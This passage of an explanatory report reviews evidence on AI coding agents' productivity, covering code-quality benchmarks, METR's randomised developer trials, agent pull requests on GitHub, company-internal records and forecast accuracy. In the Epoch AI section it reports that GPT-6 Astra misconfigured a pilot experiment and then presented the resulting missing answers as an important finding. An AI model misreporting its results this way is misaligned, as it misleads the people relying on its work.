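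None of the 15 models solved a whole problem. The best, GPT-5.5, fully solved 14.8% of the steps, taking about six minutes and $1.51 per step. A step counts as fully solved only if the program also passes all the tests from earlier steps, so one early mistake can make later steps fail too. GPT-5.5 passed all of a step's new tests in 28.1% of steps, and passed the core tests, which cover what the specification explicitly states, in 66.8%. Across all models, the share of steps that passed the core tests fell from 64.6% at the start of a problem to 35.5% at the end, while the cost per step more than doubled.

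Orlanski and colleagues also measured the quality of the code in two ways. "Verbosity" is the share of lines that are duplicated or that match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. "Erosion" is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. They calculate it from each function's cyclomatic complexity, which is the number of independent paths through the function and grows with every "if" or loop. A function's weight is

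complexity × √(lines of code)

and erosion is the share of the total weight that belongs to functions with a complexity above 10.

A program might have two small functions, each 16 lines long with a complexity of 4, and one large function, 36 lines long with a complexity of 12. The small functions weigh 4 × √16 = 16 each and the large one weighs 12 × √36 = 72, so erosion is 72/104, or 69%. If the programmer split the large function into three with a complexity of 5 each, erosion would drop to zero.

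The agents' code averaged 68%, close to the figure in this example. One run by Claude Opus 4.7 shows how a program can reach that level. Its main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight steps. The model had written nearly the same code for each of seven options instead of writing it once and reusing it.

For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 open-source Python projects, from hobby projects to major frameworks. The last two rows of the table show results for GPT-5.5, one with a plain instruction to solve the problem and the other with a prompt that listed bad habits to avoid.

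| Code | Verbosity | Erosion | Steps fully solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 473 open-source projects | 19% | 34% | |
| All agents | 44% | 68% | |
| GPT-5.5, plain prompt | 32% | 49% | 14.8% |
| GPT-5.5, told to avoid bad habits | 21% | 21% | 9.2% |

Erosion increased during 77% of the agents' runs, compared with 53% of the open-source projects' histories. It also grew about five times as fast per step in the agents' runs, but that ratio is less informative because the steps differ. An agent's step adds a whole new feature to a young, small program, while a project's step is the interval between two sampled changes to what is often a much larger program.

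The verbosity measure may also be somewhat unfair to agents, because Orlanski and colleagues drew some of its 137 patterns from wasteful code that agents had written. But the patterns don't explain why the code got worse over time, because matches per line hardly increased during the runs, while duplicated code nearly doubled.

The prompt against bad habits brought GPT-5.5's erosion below the average for the open-source projects. This supports METR's view that better instructions could prevent many complaints about quality. But GPT-5.5 solved fewer steps with this prompt, and in most cases the code started out better but still deteriorated from step to step. Newer models than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 may solve more steps and write code that deteriorates less.

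These measures also can't replace a maintainer's judgment. A program can score well on both and still be confusing, and a long function is sometimes the clearest way to write something. If agents do most future maintenance, duplicated code may matter less than it does to people, who have to remember to change every copy.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks based on its staff's work and graded the results by the criteria it would use for an employee (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Only some of the work involves programming. In the first round, in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the criteria on average. No model met the employee standard in that round or when Hong tested a later group that included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

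Hong and colleagues report that the models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that called for judgment. In practice, coding and judgment are hard to separate. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models, it set their token budget too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. The code had run, but GPT-6 Astra presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models' abilities. An automatic test of the code could easily have missed this mistake, and a colleague would have had to read the results closely to notice it.

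A score of 65% doesn't mean the models save 65% of the work. Hong and colleagues point out that the models may have met the easier criteria, and that someone still has to find and correct every mistake. Epoch AI would have rejected the same work or asked for revisions if an employee had submitted it.

Epoch AI originally included making a basic chart in the test, but dropped the task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Its staff now leave part of that job to AI. The finding that no model met the standard therefore applies only to the remaining tasks.

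## Randomised trials of developers working with AI

Programmers who use AI differ in other ways from those who don't, so comparing the two groups is a poor way to measure uplift. In the study by Wang and colleagues, freelancers who handed whole tasks to AI were slower than those who used none. AI may have slowed them down, but they may also have been slower workers to begin with, or have turned to AI because they were already stuck. In a randomised trial, researchers choose at random who may use AI, so if the trial is large enough, the two groups will be about equal in skill and in the difficulty of their tasks.

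Researchers can randomise by person or by task. If they randomise by person, each participant works either always with AI or always without it. Such a trial needs many participants, because programmers' speeds vary widely. Suppose 50 people do a task with AI, 50 others do it without, and the AI group takes 20% less time. If times vary as much as METR estimates for its own tasks, the 95% confidence interval would run from 43% less time to 12% more, so the trial couldn't rule out that AI made no difference.

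When researchers randomise tasks instead of developers, each developer does some tasks with AI and some without, so her general speed affects both groups of tasks equally. This design needs far fewer people, but the result depends on which tasks developers bring to the trial, and by late 2025 that had become a serious problem.

### The first trials

Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, had freelance programmers write an HTTP server, a program that answers requests from web browsers. Those who could use GitHub Copilot took 55.8% less time than those who could not, so they were about 2.3 times as fast. Three of the four authors worked at GitHub or its owner, Microsoft.

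Trials inside companies found smaller effects. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) summarises two of them. At Google, 96 developers did a realistic task in C++, and those with AI features were 21% faster on average. The difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for how proficient the developers were and how well they knew this kind of task. At ANZ Bank, about 100 people solved short algorithmic problems in Python and were 42.3% faster with Copilot. Senior developers benefited most at Google, whereas at ANZ Bank the people who knew Python least well did.

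Three larger experiments, at Microsoft, Accenture and a Fortune 100 firm, followed 4,867 developers in their normal jobs. Those with an AI assistant completed 26% more tasks, according to *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026). *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) says junior developers accounted for most of the gain, while senior developers who knew their code well gained little or nothing. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) cites increases in weekly pull requests of 12.9% to 21.8% at Microsoft and 7.5% to 8.7% at Accenture.

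These trials provide little evidence about coding agents. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) points out that this literature covers tools that complete a programmer's code or answer questions in a chat.

### METR's 2025 trial

The early trials also had weaknesses that Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) set out to avoid in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Writing a basic HTTP server is unlike most programming work, and models have probably seen many similar servers in training. The field experiments used real work but measured it by counting things like pull requests. A developer with AI might split one change into three pull requests, raising the count without doing more work.

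For METR's trial, Becker and colleagues recruited 16 developers who regularly worked on large open-source projects. The developers had an average of five years' experience on their project, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour.

Each developer supplied a list of real tasks from the project, none meant to take more than two hours. One task involved a text tool that split "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" into three sentences because it treated every exclamation mark as the end of one. The developer forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. Because the assignment came last, a developer couldn't change what counted as a task after learning whether she could use AI.

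When the trial allowed AI, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. They mostly chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in chat and agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They submitted their work to the project for the usual review and reported how long it took, including any changes the reviewer asked for. Most also recorded their screens.

The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. In the raw averages, AI-allowed tasks took 34% longer, but they were also slightly harder, judging by the developers' forecasts. The 19% figure corrects for this difference in difficulty.

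The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20%. For a task that takes an hour without AI, they expected to need about 46 minutes, actually needed 71, and afterwards believed they had needed 48. Outside experts were even further off, with 34 economists predicting an average cut of 39% and 54 machine-learning specialists predicting 38%.

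The developers misjudged the effect of AI, but they could usually tell a long task from a short one. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without.

### Why AI slowed the developers down

Allowing AI slowed the developers down even though they were free not to use it, so they must often have used it where it didn't save time. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five, including overoptimism about AI. Some developers said working with AI took less effort, which could be a good reason to accept a slower pace, but the evidence on whether this contributed to the slowdown was unclear.

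The other four causes were the developers' familiarity with their projects, the projects' size and complexity, the unwritten knowledge needed to work on them, and the unreliability of the AI. Developers lost more time on tasks they knew well. Maintainers work many times faster than newcomers to their project, so an agent that matches a newcomer may save a maintainer very little time.

Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. In the effective speed-up formula, this corresponds to a low success rate, at which checking and redoing the work can easily take more time than the AI saves. In the screen recordings, developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and reviewing the output. They were also idle for somewhat longer.

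Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, so lack of practice might also explain the slowdown. But those who had used it were slowed down about as much, and nobody clearly improved over their first 30 to 50 hours with it. Larger gains might still come with more practice or better habits. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant reports discovering that Cursor can ring a bell when a reply is ready, and expecting this to save a lot of time. The same developer had also lost time repeatedly correcting the same small breaches of the project's conventions, which stored instructions could have prevented. In the recordings, developers spent only 4% of their time waiting for the AI, so a bell would mainly help people who start doing something else while they wait.

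Sixteen developers is a small sample, and the confidence interval comes close to zero. *modelling variation in the metr uplift study* estimates that repeat trials might find anything from 55% less time to 193% more if the effect of AI varied between settings as much as effects do in medical and economic trials. It puts the probability of a slowdown at 66% to 79%, much lower than the headline result suggests. Becker and colleagues warn against generalising, and say their results are consistent with AI greatly speeding up work on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

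The trial also supports the criticism of earlier productivity measures. With AI allowed, developers wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work. Because the tasks took 19% longer, this amounts to roughly a quarter more lines per hour actually worked. Measuring productivity by lines of code would therefore have shown a sizeable gain, even though the developers took longer to finish.

### The follow-up and its missing tasks

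METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks from 143 code repositories. The newly recruited developers worked on more varied projects, some of which were smaller and less mature. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, by Becker, Rush and colleagues, reported the results on 24 February 2026.

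| Developers | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 (16) | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers (10) | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers (47) | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the newer intervals include zero. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much more. The evidence is weak mainly because the trial was missing many of the people and tasks that AI would have helped most.

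More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably led more to refuse. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand.

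In an invented example, a developer has ten tasks that would each take her an hour by hand. AI makes no difference to six of them and cuts the other four to 15 minutes each. With AI, all ten take seven hours instead of ten, a saving of 30%. But if she holds back the four tasks that AI helps with, the trial will find no saving. Contributing more tasks like the other six, or randomising more carefully, would not fix this, because random assignment makes the comparison fair only for the tasks that enter the trial.

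Some developers also failed to finish tasks that they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If the unfinished tasks were mostly long and tedious, the remaining ones would make working without AI look faster than it is.

Agents caused a different problem, because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running. Suppose a developer spends an hour switching between two tasks that agents are working on. If she reports an hour for each task, the trial records two hours for one hour of work, and AI looks slower than it was. If she reports only the minutes she spent typing instructions, she may leave out the time lost in switching, and AI looks faster than it was. Several developers told METR that they struggled to say how long a task had taken.

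METR expects that the refusals and missing tasks make its estimate a lower bound on the effect for these developers. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) estimated how much higher the true figure might be. METR's data gave a speed-up of 6% across the whole sample, and the reanalysis gave 20% under assumptions chosen to favour a large effect. That is still far below what many developers report, although the reanalysis can't fully account for people who never joined.

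METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the trial's method "now unreliable". METR considered shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay, so that fewer people would refuse to take part or hold tasks back. It also considered randomising people instead of tasks. Participants would then have no reason to hold back particular tasks, but those assigned to work without AI would have to do so for the whole trial, so even more people would refuse to take part. A third option was to give everyone the same task.

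### Felt speed and measured speed

The first trial found a gap of about 39 percentage points between how much time developers thought AI had saved and how much it had actually saved. Surveys can't detect such a gap because they have no measurement of time saved to compare the answers with. In May, METR (2026) published a survey that asked about speed and value separately. The 349 technical workers who responded gave median estimates that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, but METR says there are reasons to doubt that the effect is so large.

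People can misjudge their own speed. Even when they judge it correctly, they can overstate AI's benefit, because AI changes which tasks they take on. A METR note on task substitution, also from May, distinguishes uplift on old tasks, uplift on new tasks and uplift in value.

Suppose a programmer used to spend 40 hours a week on maintenance. With AI she does maintenance 1.2 times as fast, and she now spends 30 hours on it, completing what used to take 36. In the other ten hours she builds ten small charting tools that would each have taken ten hours by hand, a speed-up of 10. If someone asks how long this week's work would have taken without AI, she can truthfully answer 136 hours, or 3.4 times as long. But she never built such tools before because they weren't worth ten hours each. If each is worth as much to her employer as an hour and a half of her old maintenance work, the value of her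 week has risen from 40 hours of that work to 51, a factor of about 1.3.

METR's trials avoided part of this problem by fixing the tasks in advance, but some developers in the second trial said agents had changed the kinds of task they attempted. The trial could time those tasks with and without AI, but the difference in time wouldn't show how much more valuable the developers' work had become.

### Comparing two models instead

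*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) notes that randomised field experiments had compared access to AI with no access. METR's pilot of 30 November 2026 instead compared two models, and people were 1.8 times as fast with Claude Fable 5 as with Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone worked on the same task and had AI, so nobody had to agree to work without it.

The design deals with several faults of the earlier trials. Participants can't hold back tasks, and METR counts hours of active human work, so time when only the agents are working doesn't distort the result. But Fable 5's speed-up over working without AI depends on how much Opus 4.6 helps, which the pilot didn't measure. If Opus 4.6 doubled people's speed on this task, Fable 5 would make them 3.6 times as fast as without AI. If Opus 4.6 made no difference, the figure would be 1.8, and if it slowed them down, the figure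 would be lower.

The task was to make a training script run faster, and on such a task people's measured speed-up also depends on how quickly progress slows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people with the older model cut a script's running time from 60 minutes to 22 in five hours, and to 20 in another three. If people with the newer model reach 20 minutes in five hours, they count as 1.6 times as fast, although after five hours their script takes only two minutes less to run.

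The pilot used one task, which is too few to show how much Fable 5 speeds up programming in general. Speeding up a script also suits an agent better than much of a programmer's job does, because the agent has a clear number to improve. METR published the pilot as a research note, which gets less review than its main research.

### Quality and later upkeep

Researchers have measured many things besides time. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, a review of studies of AI coding assistants, Wittig and Mailach (2026) counted 187 different measures related to productivity. A typical study used about five. They conclude that AI assistants can support productivity, but that the evidence doesn't yet allow simple conclusions that hold in every context.

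AI could save time today but add work later if it leaves behind code that is harder to change. This was not an obvious problem in METR's first trial, where pull requests were of similar quality with and without AI, and reviewers' comments led to about the same amount of extra work. But the trial followed each change only until the project accepted it, so it couldn't measure later upkeep.

Borg and colleagues tested how using AI to write code affects its later maintenance, with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application with or without an AI assistant. In the second phase, the researchers randomly assigned new participants to extend one of the resulting programs without AI. These newcomers took about as long whether or not the earlier developer had used AI, and the quality of their code didn't differ significantly,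 though the trial could have missed a small effect.

In the first phase, the median time was 30.7% lower with AI. Borg and colleagues treat this figure as observational, so it is weaker evidence than the result on upkeep.

The experiment took place in late 2024, when most assistants still completed code or answered questions. It also covered only one later change. In SlopCodeBench, where agents kept extending their own programs without a person's help, duplicated code built up over many steps. The two results are compatible, because a developer who reviews each suggestion may prevent the duplication that agents produce when they work alone, and one change may be too few for the damage to show.

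Code can also become harder to maintain because its author understands it less well. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports that coding agents improve productivity but harm understanding. Borg and colleagues' trial couldn't have detected this harm, because the people who made the later changes were new to the code in both groups. Detecting it would require developers to return months later and change their own programs, some written with AI and some without.

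## Records of agents at work in companies and open-source projects

Records of ordinary work cover hundreds of thousands of tasks, compared with about 800 in the larger of METR's two trials. Nobody prepared these tasks for a test, and they include vague requests, plans that change halfway and private code that a benchmark designer could not publish.

These records have no matched comparison group, because people give agents the jobs they expect agents to do well and keep the rest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that maintainers accept 90% of documentation fixes and 60% of new features, whoever wrote them. If documentation fixes make up 80% of agents' pull requests but only 20% of people's, and new features make up the rest, maintainers will accept 84% of the agents' pull requests and 66% of the people's. The agents will look better even though they do no better than people on either kind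 of change.

### Pull requests on GitHub

*The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) introduced AIDev, a dataset of about 456,000 pull requests by five coding agents (Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code). An enlarged 2026 version contains 932,791 pull requests from 116,211 repositories. Researchers find such pull requests through traces the tools leave, such as a line crediting the agent as co-author, so they miss an agent's work when a developer removes the traces and submits the code as her own.

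Agents were often faster than people, but projects accepted the agents' pull requests less often. One developer submitted as many pull requests in three days with an agent as in the previous three years. The agents' changes were structurally simpler than people's, so those three days of pull requests don't amount to three years of work.

The gap in acceptance between pull requests made with agents and those made without them can be small. Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, studied 567 pull requests that developers had made with Claude Code in 157 open-source projects. The projects accepted 83.8% of them, compared with 91.0% of human pull requests. They merged about 55% of the accepted Claude Code pull requests without further changes.

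METR's maintainers were much harsher on the patches that agents wrote for SWE-bench, probably in part because those patches came straight from the agent. On GitHub, a developer has usually chosen the task and can read, repair or throw away the result before anyone else sees it. The 83.8% therefore measures a person and an agent working together, and it excludes an unknown number of failed attempts.

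The tools also differ in when they open a pull request. In 2025, Copilot's agent opened a draft pull request as soon as it started work, so even its failed attempts counted as pull requests. Codex users could look at the finished change first and open a pull request only if they liked it. Codex would therefore have a higher acceptance rate even if both agents wrote equally good code.

Time to merge is a poor measure of programming speed because it includes the wait for a reviewer. If an agent writes a change in ten minutes and the maintainer looks at it two days later, the recorded time is two days. A developer who started the agent and also runs the project may merge the change within a minute. Even after merging a change, a project can reverse it or spend days repairing it.

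In *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon*, Weale, Yang and Biernat (2026) describe leaving Google's model to work for 11 hours on the company's open-source kit for building agents. The agent had to find out why the software, which has nearly 800 source files and almost 17,000 tests, was slow. Two of its optimisations shipped, cutting the time the software needs to prepare a long session by about 40% and making it load 21% faster. Engineers rejected four others in review. Google picked this example to promote a new model, so the usual share of rejected changes may be higher.

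### OpenAI's records of its own researchers

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) sorts the tasks that the company's researchers gave to coding agents by how long a person would have needed. These times are estimates, because nobody timed a person doing the tasks. An AI classifier judged from the records whether the agent had succeeded.

OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which could change the success rate a great deal. If 40 of 100 tasks clearly succeeded, 20 clearly failed and 40 were unclear, the reported success rate would be 67%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 80%. The excluded tasks may well include failures, such as when a researcher gave up on an agent and did the job herself without leaving a clear record.

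OpenAI published a second report, subtitled *The jagged frontier*, on 18 November. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives its main figures, which count only tasks that agents completed without anyone stepping in. The last two rows of this table come from fitting METR's curve to the two success rates, with each range of task lengths placed at its geometric midpoint, and are not OpenAI's own figures.

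| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% time horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min |
| Implied 80% time horizon | 13 min | 16 min |

The implied 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.6 in seven months, or one doubling every five months. The 80% horizon hardly changed. But two points are very few for fitting a curve. If agents had completed 48% of the shorter tasks in October instead of 46%, the 80% horizon would be 26 minutes.

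Success also depended on the kind of work. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Because these rates differ so much, the overall success rate can change when researchers delegate different tasks, even if the agents' ability stays the same. If researchers gave agents equal numbers of both kinds, the overall rate would be 52%. With three monitoring tasks for every coding task, it would be about 66% with the same model. The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI's mix of tasks did change, so better choices about what to delegate may explain part of the improvement since March.

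*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices in October, up from a little over $600 in mid-August. Some used as much as $23,000 a day. Agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. These figures don't measure output, because an agent that runs all night and fails still adds a full workday to the total.

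Other measures in the September report are closer to output but also flawed. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI also had much more computing power than in 2025. Traffic fell on one of the main internal channels where researchers ask other teams for technical help, and one team stopped holding its help sessions. Agents were evidently answering questions that used to take up colleagues' time, and counts of code or experiments do not include this help.

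OpenAI also asked 101 people how much of their team they would give up in exchange for three months with the best agents. The median answer was 40%. To get as much done with 60% of its people, a team would need each person to do about 1.7 times as much, so that is roughly the uplift these people believe they get. The trade was hypothetical, and METR's first trial showed how wrong such beliefs can be. In interviews, researchers also complained of "AI slop" and criticised the agents' research judgment.

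### Naam's comparison with METR's horizons

Naam used this kind of data to argue that METR's chart misleads people about real work. He compared the 80% time horizons inside OpenAI and Google with those that equally capable models would have on METR's tasks. The horizons on METR's tasks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Google's figure comes from the October model card for Gemini 4 Argon.

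Naam also compares the companies' internal horizons with a second estimate of METR's 80% horizon, 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September. That estimate is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, so the internal horizons are about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. OpenAI's 12 minutes is close to the 16 minutes implied by the company's two published success rates. If the 33-fold and 41-fold ratios use the same internal figures, they were calculated from METR horizons of between six and seven hours.

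So the size of the gap depends heavily on which METR horizon one uses. Naam estimated both horizons from models' scores on the ECI, Epoch AI's combined scale of benchmarks, rather than measuring them. In March, METR published an 80% horizon of 1 hour 10 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, about six times OpenAI's internal figure for a later period with better models.

The ECI, which critics say may be the wrong measure for such an estimate, would have to be off by about 25 points, or nearly two years of progress, to explain the whole 33-fold gap. This assumes that five points on the ECI equal one doubling of the horizon. The gap also appears without the ECI. METR's November update gave GPT-6 Astra a 50% horizon of about a work week, which is 18 times the 2 hours 13 minutes implied by OpenAI's October data. Another objection, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies in the comparison, can't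 explain this difference because both figures are for OpenAI's own models.

Differences in how METR and OpenAI count human time could explain much more of the difference. METR times people who are new to a project. OpenAI's estimates may assume a researcher who knows the code, and on METR's own projects, people who knew the code were 5 to 18 times as fast as contractors. If so, a task that counts as 20 minutes at OpenAI might count as 1 hour 40 minutes to 6 hours at METR. Adjusting for this would reduce Naam's factor of 33 to between 2 and 7. ErnestScribbler estimates that errors in METR's human times could move the ratio by another factor of 2.3 in either direction.

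Real work also includes tasks that nobody could complete as stated, because the idea behind an experiment is wrong or the data doesn't exist. Benchmark designers try to remove such tasks. Critics also raised this point with Naam. Even a few impossible tasks can greatly shorten an 80% horizon. If 15% of tasks are impossible, whatever their length, an agent must succeed on 94% of the possible ones to succeed on 80% of all tasks. On METR's curve with a slope of 0.7, this cuts the 80% horizon to a quarter. If more than 20% of tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent would have no 80% horizon.

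OpenAI's success rate also includes tasks in which people intervened, whereas METR's agents work without help. In the six months before Openai's September report, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, so counting only unaided successes cuts the success rate on these tasks by more than half. However, METR's agents start with complete instructions, while a researcher may interrupt an agent because it has gone wrong, or because she forgot to mention something or changed her mind.

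Together, these differences could explain a factor of 33, but nobody has measured how large any of them is in OpenAI's or Google's data. A gap of this size is consistent with METR's expectation that time horizons across all economically valuable tasks range over "several orders of magnitude". Naam's comparison is therefore weak evidence that METR mismeasured its own tasks. Whichever explanation is right, the comparison is better evidence against assuming that a company can hand over a week of its own work to an agent with a time horizon of a week.

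Naam also says that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts. The 80% figures in the table support this, but the 50% figures show growth only somewhat slower than METR's doubling every 3.6 months. Researchers who trust their agents more may also give them harder or vaguer tasks of the same length, which would hold the success rate down as models improve.

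### METR's assessment of Anthropic

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. METR estimated that Anthropic's models have improved on well-specified tasks about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with the research.

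The estimate of the pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. It also relies on models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with only the public models, one could argue that there was a single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. Outsiders can't check METR's reasoning in full, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its own AI research, though AI was automating some parts of it.

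METR's factor of two describes how quickly models' benchmark results rise, not how quickly programmers work. That rate also depends on computing power, experiments and the quality of the ideas. If most of the time went into waiting for experiments, programmers could work five times as fast and models might improve only slightly faster.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, tries to work backwards from METR's figure to the uplift for researchers. Better models come from more computing power and from better methods. If computing power grows at its old pace, she reasons, methods must improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods in turn takes both labour and computing power for experiments. She assumes that the two matter equally, so that the rate of discovery is proportional to

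√(labour × computing power for experiments)

If computing power stays fixed, doubling the rate takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Cotra raises her guess to about ten because the easiest improvements run out sooner when research goes faster.

The answer depends heavily on the assumption that the rate grows with the square root of labour. If the exponent were 0.7 instead of 0.5, doubling the rate would take only 2.7 times the labour, and tripling it 4.8 times. Cotra calls her figure very uncertain but notes that Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12. Those reports are weak support for her figure. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey of Anthropic staff, criticised its sample size and framing, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

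### The share of code written by AI

Companies often quote the share of their code that AI writes. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put it at more than a quarter of new code in October 2024 and well over 30% in April 2025. In January 2026, Anthropic told the magazine Fortune that its share was between 70% and 90%.

These percentages don't all measure the same thing. Pichai's included suggestions that engineers accepted while typing, so a line completed by an editor adds to the share just as a whole feature written by an agent does. The figures do show that engineers at these companies rely on AI for much of their typing.

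The share of code written by AI does not measure how fast programmers work. Suppose a programmer writes 200 lines a day by hand. With an agent, she still produces 200 lines a day, 180 of them written by the agent, because she spends the time she saves on instructions, review and repairs. AI writes 90% of her code, but she works no faster. If the agent repeats itself and writes 380 lines for the same features, its share rises to 95%, but she doesn't finish them any sooner. In METR's first trial, developers with AI produced more lines per hour but took longer to complete their tasks.

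Writing code is also only part of a programmer's job. If it takes up 30% of her week and AI does all of it instantly, with no need for checking, she gets through her work 1.4 times as fast. The share of code written by AI is then 100%, even though agents could still take over testing, debugging and planning.

Anthropic has begun to publish a measure that avoids some of these problems. It weights tasks in AI research and development by how long they would take people. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task if it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. If those tasks took people no time and nothing else changed, staff would finish the same work 1.35 times as fast. Supervising these tasks takes staff time, which makes the actual speedup smaller, but staff also get help on tasks Claude doesn't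 lead, which makes it larger. Some of the ratings behind the 26% come from Claude itself.

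## Forecasts drawn from the trends and how they turned out

Forecasters extend the trends in benchmark scores and time horizons to predict how well agents will program in a year or two. The dates on several of these forecasts have now passed. Forecasters expected agents to improve faster on SWE-bench Verified in 2025 than they did. Two prominent forecasts of time horizons later turned out to be too low.

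### Forecasts for 2025

AI 2027, a scenario of very fast AI progress published in April 2025, predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would reach 85% by the end of August 2025. The actual best at that point was about 75%. Scores passed 85% between February and April 2026, so the forecast was six to eight months early.

How far the forecast missed depends on the starting score. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario, starts from 72%, so the score rose 2.5 points instead of 13, about a fifth of the forecast pace. Aaron Staley, commenting on the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), puts the best score at the scenario's release at about 64%, so the rise was 11 points instead of 21, about half the forecast pace. The 72% figure matches the score OpenAI had reported for o3, which it had announced but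 not yet released.

The AI Futures Project estimates that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of its scenario's pace, based on the scenario's 15 measurable predictions for that year. It averaged the predictions within categories first, because seven of them were about computing power. A plain average would have given 75%.

The 80% time horizon had kept up with a central version of the group's April 2025 model, but not with the graph the group first showed readers, which contained an error. Another commenter on tdo's thread read that graph as showing an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. In early 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon at 1 hour 10 minutes.

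A larger group also overestimated progress on SWE-bench. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey in which 421 people, most with some AI experience, forecast the best benchmark scores at the end of 2025. The table shows the three benchmarks closest to programming.

| Benchmark | Best score at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% (71.7% with o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
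| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Cybench, a set of hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |

On RE-Bench, the starting code scores 0 and human experts score 1. The median forecast was nearly exact, but the result comes from one model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven tasks, and another model might have scored higher.

Forecasters who explained their SWE-bench numbers said that companies were optimising for the benchmark and that scores tend to rise quickly once they pass the middle of the range. Epoch AI finds these arguments reasonable and is slightly puzzled that scores didn't get closer to 90%. The models it had run on the benchmark together solved 87% of the problems, so a score of 88% would have required one model to solve more problems than all of them combined. On Cybench, some forecasters did not extend the existing trend, and many thought companies would be reluctant to publish high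 hacking scores.

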